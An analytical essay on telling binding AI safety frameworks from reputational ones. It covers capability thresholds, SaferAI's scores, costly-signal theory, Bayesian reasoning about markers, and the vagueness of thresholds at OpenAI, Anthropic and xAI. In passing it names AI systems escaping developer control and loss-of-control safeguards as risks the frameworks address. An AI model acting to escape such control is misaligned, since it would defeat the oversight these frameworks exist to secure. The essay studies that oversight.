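# How to tell a binding AI safety framework from a reputational one

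## What AI safety frameworks contain and how they have been scored

An AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe, hard-to-reverse risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with building biological weapons, automated cyberattacks on infrastructure, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Examples of frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The first frameworks were voluntary, although laws in California and the European Union now refer to them. A framework is binding if it changes what the company does when a commitment conflicts with its other interests. Outsiders who want to know whether a framework is binding usually have to start with its text.

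### The if-then structure

Under most frameworks, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must take certain precautions before going further. OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons is typical. It addresses the threat that someone without specialist training makes a known biological or chemical weapon with a model's help. The rule sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that triggers a response. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold when it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Staff test the model against that description. If it reaches the threshold, OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before release. These are measures that lower the risk, such as filters against misuse, monitoring of users, or protection of the model's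 weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy). An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

The required response is what the company must do once a model crosses a threshold. A determination is the company's formal finding that a model has or has not crossed the threshold, or that the safeguards suffice. Developers often report determinations in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

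The OpenAI example contains two kinds of threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes "enabling capability thresholds", which concern what a model could do without additional safeguards, from thresholds for acceptable training or deployment, which concern the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI's description of the novice is an enabling capability threshold, and its requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is an acceptability threshold. The requirement is much looser than the description, and it determines whether the model ships. According to the Forum, the if-then form suits risks that have not yet appeared, because a developer can avoid spending on safeguards too early and still has a fixed point at which it must act.

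Not every framework has all of these parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published frameworks; METR is a research organization that helped originate the idea of such frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, and eleven describe protection of model weights. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. The threats that appear most often in them are biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

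### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first AI safety framework on September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed with a beta version in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework in 2024. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks under what are known as the Seoul commitments. Four more companies have joined since. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. When the nonprofit SaferAI reviewed the field in early 2026, several signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

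Safety frameworks change often, so anyone judging one has to name the version. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, including version 3.0, a complete rewrite released in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026.

OpenAI's current text, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 15, 2025. OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI had promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

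Anthropic and OpenAI have each also issued a second document aimed at legal compliance, Anthropic in December 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. METR's December 2025 list gives version 3.0 for Google DeepMind's framework.

### How SaferAI scored the texts

METR recorded which elements a framework contains, and SaferAI graded how well each framework covers them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the March 2026 version, they applied 65 weighted criteria to each company, for a total of 780 company-criterion pairs.

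The criteria fall into four dimensions, and each dimension supplies a quarter of the overall score:

- Risk identification: how the company finds and models risks, including risks that nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company will accept, and which measurable thresholds follow from that.
- Risk treatment: which safeguards it will use, and how it checks that they work.
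- Risk governance: who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits it, and what the public gets to see.

Each pair received a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means that the company does not mention the matter, 50% that it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100% that it meets the criterion to the highest possible standard. One criterion is whether the company states in words the most risk it is willing to accept in each domain. Meta received 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it means to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind received 10% because it refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. Discretionary language such as "may consider", which leaves the choice to the developer, scores lower than a firm "will".

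One researcher first scored three of the dimensions, and a second scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. Every score has published reasoning and supporting quotations, so readers who disagree can see where.

The scoring criteria are demanding. They come from a risk management framework that Siméon Campos and colleagues published in 2025, and Campos and two of those colleagues also worked on the scoring. The scorers call the criteria an aspirational benchmark, so the differences between companies' scores matter more than how far each score falls below 100%. The scorers disclose that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

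| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
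| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best of all peers | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

Overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reaches 50% in any dimension.

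Companies describe their decision procedures more fully than the standard they will apply. Nine of the twelve score at least 50% on having a defined protocol for decisions to proceed or stop, but none reaches 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable. Eight companies score zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other four score 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control over an AI system is 6%.

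*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares five of the frameworks with international risk management standards and finds similar gaps. The frameworks often leave out what counts as a risk, why a threshold is set where it is, and how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. This evidence is not fully independent, because three of the paper's authors work at SaferAI. The paper also gives the frameworks some credit that a low percentage score does not reflect. The international standards are often abstract, were not written with frontier AI in mind, and lack frontier-specific devices such as the frameworks' capability thresholds.

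The last row of the table shows that a company would score 51%, nearly three times the median, if it copied the best provision any of the twelve has adopted on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that low scores may reflect companies' choices more than limits on what is feasible. The gap is widest in governance, where the best available score is 75% and the median is 20%. Companies could borrow governance practices from banking or aviation, which have long used risk committees and internal audit. In risk analysis, the best available score is only 28%, which Stelling and colleagues take as a hint that good methods may not exist yet.

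However, that 28% looks too low. It equals OpenAI's score in the dimension, but other companies score higher than OpenAI on several criteria within that dimension. For instance, G42 scores 90% on describing how secure a model must be at each capability level, while OpenAI scores 10%. A composite of the best provisions should therefore score higher than OpenAI alone. If so, the overall 51% is also too low, by one point for every four missing from the 28%, and the case that methods are lacking is weaker than it appears.

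The 51% is also uncertain proof of feasibility because, on 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that the authors count as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Perhaps the leaders could learn from the others. The authors also suggest that a company with weaker models can write ambitious text more easily because it faces less pressure to carry it out.

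### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, not system cards, research papers or internal practice. A company that manages risk well will therefore score badly if it writes little about it, and one with a well-written framework will score well even if it doesn't follow through. As an example of a company not following through, Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a document much like a system card) after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

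The ranking also depends on what evidence is scored. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind here, but on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers what companies do beyond their frameworks, Google DeepMind gets 20% and Meta gets 5%. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modeling threats and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases like "if deemed necessary".

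The scores also mostly measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company can earn credit for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or for promising an audit by a firm that lacks the expertise or independence to find problems. Scorers also have to use judgment, since the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not sharp. A one-point lead, such as Anthropic's over OpenAI, is not evidence of a better framework.

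The highest score in the table is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which is no longer in force. Version 3.0 replaced it after the assessment closed.

### Internal use and outside accountability

A framework can be an internal working document in which staff record how the company currently handles risk, and which they revise as they learn. It can also be a public standard that regulators, investors and citizens use to check the company's conduct. Stelling and colleagues conclude, for three reasons, that current frameworks are better suited to internal use.

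The first is discretionary language at the points that matter most. Many companies write that they "may" pause development, or will act "as appropriate", and an outsider cannot show that a company has broken such a promise. Some also tie their standards to what competitors do. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly.

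Companies also put off specifying their safeguards, committing instead to develop them once the capability is closer. This leaves outsiders nothing to examine until the risk has arrived. The remaining reason is that companies document little of their governance. When a framework does not make clear who decides and who can object, outsiders have less reason to trust that the company will apply it consistently.

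These features can all be sensible in a working document, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work against capabilities that do not exist. The paper also acknowledges the argument that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk, and it takes no position on which purpose frameworks should serve. But lawmakers have begun to rely on frameworks as public commitments, and vagueness is a defect for that purpose because outsiders cannot hold a company to practices it never promised, even if it does far more than it has written down.

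## What it means for a framework to bind, and what counts as evidence

### Three senses of "binding"

A framework can be binding because a court or regulator can enforce it, because abandoning it would hurt the company, or because it changes what the company does. It may be binding in one of these senses but not the others.

California's SB 53 gives frameworks some legal force. It requires large developers to publish a framework and, as Stelling and colleagues note, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Under the EU's AI Act, developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to supply a framework that meets set criteria. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists New York as another place where the frameworks have informed regulation.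 But a law that holds companies to their own promises can enforce only what those promises say, so a company that promised to act "as appropriate" faces little risk of penalty.

A company can also be harmed by abandoning a framework that no court would enforce. Staff may resign, customers may leave, and legislators may decide that voluntary promises are worthless. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes something like this as the original plan. He worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023 and wanted them to be "forcing functions". If a company has publicly said that training a model of a certain capability is unsafe without certain safeguards, it will presumably try very hard to have those safeguards ready. The plan required only that falling short would be embarrassing, not that the commitments be ironclad.

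Outsiders should try to determine whether a framework changes the company's conduct, because the risk depends on what the company does with its models. An unenforceable framework may lower the risk if engineers treat it as a rule, while a fully enforceable one that requires nothing new does not change it. Legal force and the consequences of abandoning a framework matter because they can change conduct. They are also easier to observe than conduct, which makes them useful as evidence, but a company can face either one and still behave as it would have anyway.

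The change in conduct also has to be in the direction of the promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, since crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. If a framework leads staff to avoid inconvenient conclusions, it has changed the company's conduct without binding it to its promise.

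A framework is reputational if it serves mainly to improve how the developer is seen and has little or no effect on what the developer does. Even a framework adopted purely for image can become binding if the company can't drop it without losing that image. A framework can also be binding in one part and reputational in another. For example, a company might hold back a model under its rule on biological weapons while its promises about loss of control change nothing. It is therefore usually more useful to judge a single commitment than the company as a whole.

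### Four test cases

Suppose two companies publish identical frameworks. Each then trains a model that seems to cross a threshold, two weeks before a competitor's launch. One company delays its release until it has built new safeguards. The other decides that its existing safeguards are sufficient and releases on schedule. The framework binds only the company that waited, but nobody could have told the two apart by reading the text, and SaferAI would give them the same score. A reader can learn from the text how easily a company could release on schedule, as the second one did, without breaking its word.

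A company whose models have never reached a threshold has had no occasion to keep or break its main promise, so its clean record is almost no evidence of what it would do. The framework may still bind, because binding depends on how the company would act if a model did reach a threshold. Some evidence can come earlier, such as money spent on securing model weights before any threshold requires it. This situation is becoming rarer among leading developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed.

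A company can also be stricter in private than on paper. Its framework might state that it "may" delay a dangerous release, while an internal rule states that it must, and staff follow the stricter rule. The company behaves well because the internal rule binds it, not because of its published framework. Outsiders will underrate the company unless it publishes the rule, but they are right to discount a rule they can't see, since managers could relax it without anyone outside noticing.

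The hardest case is a company that complies only because compliance suits it. A developer that promises to protect its model weights from thieves already has a commercial reason to do so, since the weights are among its most valuable property. It could keep that promise perfectly for years without the framework having changed anything. Compliance also suits a company that wants to avoid a fine, but there the framework has made a difference. The test is whether the company's interests would have favored the safeguard if it had never published the framework. If so, the commitment changed nothing. If the company would otherwise have skipped the safeguard, and kept it because of the prospect of a fine or a scandal, the commitment was binding. The best evidence therefore comes from occasions when keeping the promise went against the company's other interests, and a long record of compliance that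 required little sacrifice counts for little.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and commitment devices

Outsiders can't see whether a company would follow its safety framework under pressure, and the company wants to look careful whether or not it would. Economists have a well-developed theory of when to believe someone in that position.

The theory starts with cheap talk, meaning statements that do not directly affect anyone's payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If Sally would be miserable in a job that didn't fit her ability, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability even when it is low, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

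Many situations fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a quantity and a receiver who must act on the sender's report. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the quantity falls in. Sally might want to exaggerate her ability a little, but if she can only claim "low", "middling" or "high", the next claim up may exaggerate so much that it gets her a job she can't do. Coarse reports can therefore still be informative, though they become less so as the sender's and receiver's interests diverge.

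A developer that announces its commitment to safety resembles the Sally who wants the better job regardless, because it would like investors, recruits and legislators to believe the announcement whether or not it is true. Its interests overlap somewhat with theirs, since a catastrophe would hurt the developer too, so such general statements can carry at most a little information.

To learn more, outsiders need a signal that is costly to send, and more costly for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, modeled two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. Education adds nothing to their value, but each unit costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 1/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't get y* units if 2 − y* is less than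 1, so y* must be greater than 1. More productive workers will if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be less than 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly.

If education were equally hard for both groups, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. A signal is therefore informative only if it is harder to send for those who lack the quality it is supposed to show. A long and handsomely produced framework fails this test, however expensive it is, because an insincere company can pay for one as easily as a sincere company.

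The Federation of American Scientists, in *Scaling AI Safely*, reviewed the first frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI and called several of their commitments "costly signals". One was Anthropic's commitment to pause scaling if its safety procedures fell behind. But a promise to pause costs nothing on the day a company makes it. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts signals by when the sender pays and whether the payment depends on what the sender does later:

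| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Possible example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens | Building high-security storage for model weights |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | A long contract with an outside auditor |
| Reducible costs | Now, but keeping the promise offsets the cost | A deposit that the company recovers if it complies |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if the sender breaks the promise | A public promise to pause |

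CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied the same four mechanisms to AI in 2023 and likewise classed public commitments to test models as tying hands. In Quek's experiments, which concerned signals between states, tying hands made a sender more credible only when the penalty for backing down was high, and a low penalty worked no better than none.

A tied-hands promise can still separate sincere companies from insincere ones, because a company that expects to break its promise also expects a penalty. How well this works depends on how likely outsiders are to detect a breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains 20 units of goodwill by promising to pause and loses 100 if outsiders detect a breach. A sincere company puts its chance of breaking the promise at 5%, and an insincere one at 60%. If the promise is precise enough for outsiders to detect 90% of breaches,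 the expected penalty is 4.5 units for the sincere company and 54 for the insincere one, so only the sincere company gains by making the promise. If the promise is so vague that outsiders would detect only 10% of breaches, the expected penalties fall to 0.5 and 6. Both companies then make the promise, so readers can't use it to tell which one is sincere.

In the precise version, the insincere company can also make the promise and then keep it, because breaking it has become too expensive. The promise is then a commitment device rather than only a signal of the company's character. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) defines commitment devices as mechanisms that can enforce commitments, and gives escrow payments and legal contracts as examples.

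The classic account is Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that his limit is $16,000. Saying so doesn't commit him to anything. If he makes an enforceable bet with someone else that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him, so $16,000 becomes his real limit. Schelling makes the same point about a corporation's "right to be sued", which gives it the power to make promises that others will rely on. On that view, a sincere developer might welcome fines for violating its own framework.

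Schelling also describes how commitments fail, and most of these failures have counterparts in safety frameworks. A pledge of reputation requires that people know both what someone promised and what they then did. Visible loopholes weaken a commitment, as does room for judgment about whether the time to act has come. In 1950 the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. The announcement was not credible because the agency had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it had raised or cut a country's aid. A framework that calls for "stronger" safeguards without describing the ordinary ones has the same defect.

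The bet on the house also has a weakness, since the seller could pay the third party to cancel it. A developer can get out of its framework more easily, because it usually wrote the framework itself and can amend it without buying anyone's consent.

When outsiders cannot observe what they care about, Schelling suggests tying the bargain to something they can observe, as employers do when they pay a salesman by sales rather than by effort. Outsiders cannot observe whether a company has kept risk low, but they can observe whether it published a test report before release. However, a company judged by the report may attend to it and neglect the risk.

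### How much one marker should change an estimate

A marker is a feature that is more likely to be present if a framework binds than if it does not. How much more likely it is determines how far an observer who finds it should move toward believing that the framework binds. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 frameworks bind. Before looking at any particular framework, an observer should put the chance that it binds at 30%, which is the prior. Now suppose that 60% of binding frameworks provide for a yearly outside audit, against 20% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Then 180 binding frameworks and 140 non-binding ones provide for an audit. Finding an audit provision therefore raises the chance that a framework binds from 30% to 56%, which is still only a little better than even, and finding none lowers it to 18%.

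Suppose the observer then finds a second marker, a commitment to publish every determination, which also appears in 60% of binding frameworks and 20% of the others. If the two markers were independent within each group, 108 binding frameworks and 28 others would have both, and the chance that the framework is binding would rise to 79%. But the same companies tend to adopt both, since a company with a large policy team will probably write both provisions whether or not it means them. Suppose that among frameworks with an audit, 80% of the binding ones and 60% of the others also promise to publish determinations. Then 144 binding frameworks and 84 others have both markers, and the chance is only 63%. The second marker has added 7 percentage points, although it looked as strong as the first. An observer who counts each marker as separate evidence will therefore be too confident in companies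 that write thorough documents.

| Evidence found (invented numbers) | Binding | Not binding | Chance that the framework binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Audit | 180 | 140 | 56% |
| Audit and published determinations, if independent | 108 | 28 | 79% |
| Audit and published determinations, if correlated | 144 | 84 | 63% |

The real ratios are unknown. Outsiders get much less feedback about frameworks than Spence's employer gets about workers, since the employer hires people, sees how productive they are, and revises the wages offered to the next applicants. There are about a dozen frameworks, few have faced an expensive test in public, and whether a company passed is often disputable. Outsiders therefore estimate how informative a marker is mostly by reasoning about who would find it costly to copy.

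That reasoning also implies that some markers will become less reliable over time. Central questions in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) include how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for, and how the signal's meaning shifts in response to perverse incentives. Published scorecards create such an incentive. Stelling and colleagues hope that public assessment will push companies to improve, and it may, but the easiest way for a company to raise its score is to add the sentence the scorers were looking for.

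Suppose that after a few years of companies copying each other's audit provisions, 95% of binding frameworks and 70% of the others provide for an audit. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 3 to about 1.4, so finding an audit provision now raises the chance that a framework is binding from 30% to only 37%. Finding no provision has become more informative, because it now lowers that chance to 7% rather than 18%.

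Legal mandates have a similar effect. Once a law requires all large developers to include a provision, the provision is a weaker marker because its presence no longer distinguishes one developer from another. If the regulator enforces the provision, though, the frameworks may bind more than before, which would raise the prior in the example.

Markers that consist only of words should become unreliable fastest. Those that depend on someone the company does not control, such as an auditor who can publish an unfavorable finding, should stay reliable longer, because an insincere company takes a risk by copying them.

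### Which proposed criteria bear on constraint

Two early sets of criteria covered much of this ground, although neither tried to separate binding frameworks from reputational ones. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) proposes seven criteria with 21 indicators. The criteria fall into three groups: effectiveness (whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it), adherence (whether the company will follow it), and assurance (whether third parties can tell). The paper suggests that experts or auditors grade each criterion from A to F, but it does not grade any actual frameworks.

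| Group | Criterion | Indicators | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion | Quality |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions | Quality |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments, competence, resources | Constraint, but ambiguously |
| Adherence | Compliance | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight | Constraint |
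| Adherence | Empowerment | Access to resources, autonomy | Constraint |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales | Both |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review, implementation audits | Both |

Whether a framework is good and whether it constrains the company are separate questions. A well-designed framework that nobody follows still scores well on effectiveness, and a company may follow a poor one exactly. The rubric's groups roughly match this division, but external scrutiny and transparency contain criteria of both kinds. External scrutiny includes expert review, which tests whether the plan is good, and implementation audits, which test whether the company is carrying it out. Transparency includes clear wording, which lets outsiders recognize a breach, and a published rationale, which mainly helps them judge the plan.

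A high grade for feasibility could go to a well-resourced company with demanding commitments or to a company with empty ones. Alaga and colleagues reasonably reward feasible promises, because a company is less likely to keep a promise if it lacks the staff or technology to do so. But the easiest promises to keep require only what the company was going to do anyway.

The criteria that best show whether a framework constrains a developer are also among the hardest to grade from outside. Public documents do not reliably show whether safety staff have real autonomy from the product team, or whether anyone's pay depends on compliance. Partly for this reason, Alaga and colleagues recommend audits with access to confidential information, though they acknowledge that such audits depend on the developer's cooperation. An outsider who has only the framework is grading descriptions of autonomy and oversight,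 which are easy to write.

The Federation of American Scientists had earlier proposed nine criteria for these frameworks. Five mostly concern a framework's quality: covering the full range of catastrophic risks, stating how much risk is acceptable, describing the tests in detail, choosing safeguards that would work, and updating the framework as research advances. The other four bear more directly on whether the framework constrains the developer: thresholds defined well enough to hold the developer accountable, safeguards specified in advance, governance that ensures the developer carries out its commitments, and publication of most test results.

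When the Federation applied these criteria, it found weaknesses of the kind that Schelling's analysis predicts. Anthropic's first policy defined a threshold partly by whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, and reasonable people could disagree about what that meant. Safeguards are expensive, so a developer has a reason to read the phrase in its own favor. The policy also allowed a "substantial loosening" of its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly toward catastrophe. The Federation objected that Anthropic could invoke the clause whenever it judged that someone else was scaling recklessly.

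Both lists count regular revision in a framework's favor. This makes sense for quality because knowledge of the risks is changing quickly, but it also gives a company chances to remove a commitment just before it becomes hard to keep. Neither list tests whether a threshold is close enough to restrict the company in the next few years. Alaga and colleagues ask whether staff who ignore the framework face discipline, but neither list has a criterion for what happens to the company if its leaders decide to break it.

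## Specific capability thresholds

A capability threshold is specific to the degree that two informed outsiders, given the same test results, would agree on whether a model had crossed it. Suppose a framework requires safeguards if a model "substantially" increases risk. In a hypothetical test, 10% of novices complete a weapons-related laboratory task without the model, and 25% complete it with the model. One outsider could conclude that the increase is substantial because the success rate more than doubled, while another could conclude that it isn't because three-quarters of the novices still failed. If the threshold were instead at least a doubling of the success rate, both would agree that the model had crossed it.

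Comparing outsiders' judgments only works for results near the threshold, since everyone would agree that a very weak model falls below even the vaguest one. Agreement also doesn't show that the threshold is in the right place, because outsiders could agree that a model had crossed a threshold that has little to do with danger.

### Three layers

A threshold has three parts: a description of the dangerous ability, a test used as a proxy for it, and a score or judgment used to decide whether the model has it. Many frameworks are specific only about the description.

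OpenAI's rule on biological weapons, for example, describes fairly precisely who gets help, what they could make and what the help is compared with. OpenAI's legal-compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, refers to evaluations that "approximate" whether a model has reached a new tier of risk. Staff compare the results with "pre-determined" levels of performance, but the document does not state those levels. The final determination is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An outsider with the description and the test results can disagree with OpenAI's finding but can't show that the company broke a rule.

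Anthropic also leaves open which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. In version 3.4 of its policy, the company acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on them. Its first policy relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic dropped them in October 2024 because predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

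The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, found that the fuller frameworks companies published as legal deadlines approached still "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

### How the descriptions compare

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High", biology and chemistry | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
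| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Obtaining and deploying a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs | Designing and deploying a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
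| OpenAI, "High", cybersecurity | Not stated | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, including by automating them | "Existing" bottlenecks |

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons both concern help to nearly the same kind of person, but they measure that help against different baselines. Because OpenAI fixed its baseline at 2021, it can't argue that a new model adds little to what rival chatbots already offer. Anthropic's threshold is met if the model can "significantly help", but the wording doesn't specify whether that means compared with textbooks, search engines or other companies' models. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is more exact, since the model must be able to stand in for a kind of specialist of whom there are only a few hundred in the world.

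Informed readers can disagree about OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold because of the word "including". To reach the threshold, a model must remove bottlenecks "including by automating" attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. One critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls this "pretty vague" and reads automation as a requirement, so a model could massively boost human hackers without reaching the threshold. But "including" can also mean that automation is just one way to remove a bottleneck, in which case the same model would reach it. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks to compare with OpenAI's.

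Meta lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, so an outsider can at least tell whether a scenario is on the list. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, which makes the same check impossible.

The thresholds for AI that automates AI research include numbers. Anthropic's is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research done by AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled rate would make it 81-fold.

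Stating these numbers has not been enough to produce agreement. Version 3.0 of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and five weeks later Anthropic had to clarify that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Applying the definition also requires estimating how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic acknowledged in the changelog to version 3.4 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

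### How much risk is acceptable

A threshold should mark the point where risk would become unacceptable without more safeguards, so its placement depends on how much risk the company will accept. Stelling and colleagues call this the risk tolerance and want companies to express it as a probability and a severity of harm. A hypothetical example is a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 per year of contributing to an event that kills 1,000 people. All twelve companies score below 25% on defining such a tolerance, including Meta, which scores high on describing its tolerance in words.

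Companies more readily specify the severity of the harms they want to prevent than the probability they will tolerate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's August 2025 framework focused on events that cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither framework specifies how likely such an event may be before the company must act; xAI's refers only to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk". Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders then have no reference point for detecting a later weakening.

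### xAI's numerical thresholds

xAI is the developer that came closest to publishing all three layers. Its draft framework, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), dates from February 10, 2025, and a second copy from February 20. The draft named public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and put a percentage next to each. They covered virology laboratory skills (the Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT), knowledge useful for weapons (WMDP), errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench) and hacking challenges (Cybench).

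xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025) reports test scores for Grok 4. xAI removed the model's safeguards for these tests. Where the card gives two scores, one is for the consumer product and the other is for the version sold to developers.

| Benchmark | Example threshold in the draft | Reference score in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15% | 35.4% (best AI model) | 60–71%, text questions only |
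| WMDP, biology | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 87–88% |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | 79% (human experts) | Not reported |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 38.4% (average expert) | 44–47% |
| Cybench | 30% | 35% (leading model) | 43% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 79% |

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* correctly pointed out that Grok 4's cyber results were "well above the example thresholds" and that the final framework, dated August 20, 2025, no longer contained those thresholds. Grok 4's biology results also exceeded the draft's thresholds, by a factor of at least four on the virology test.

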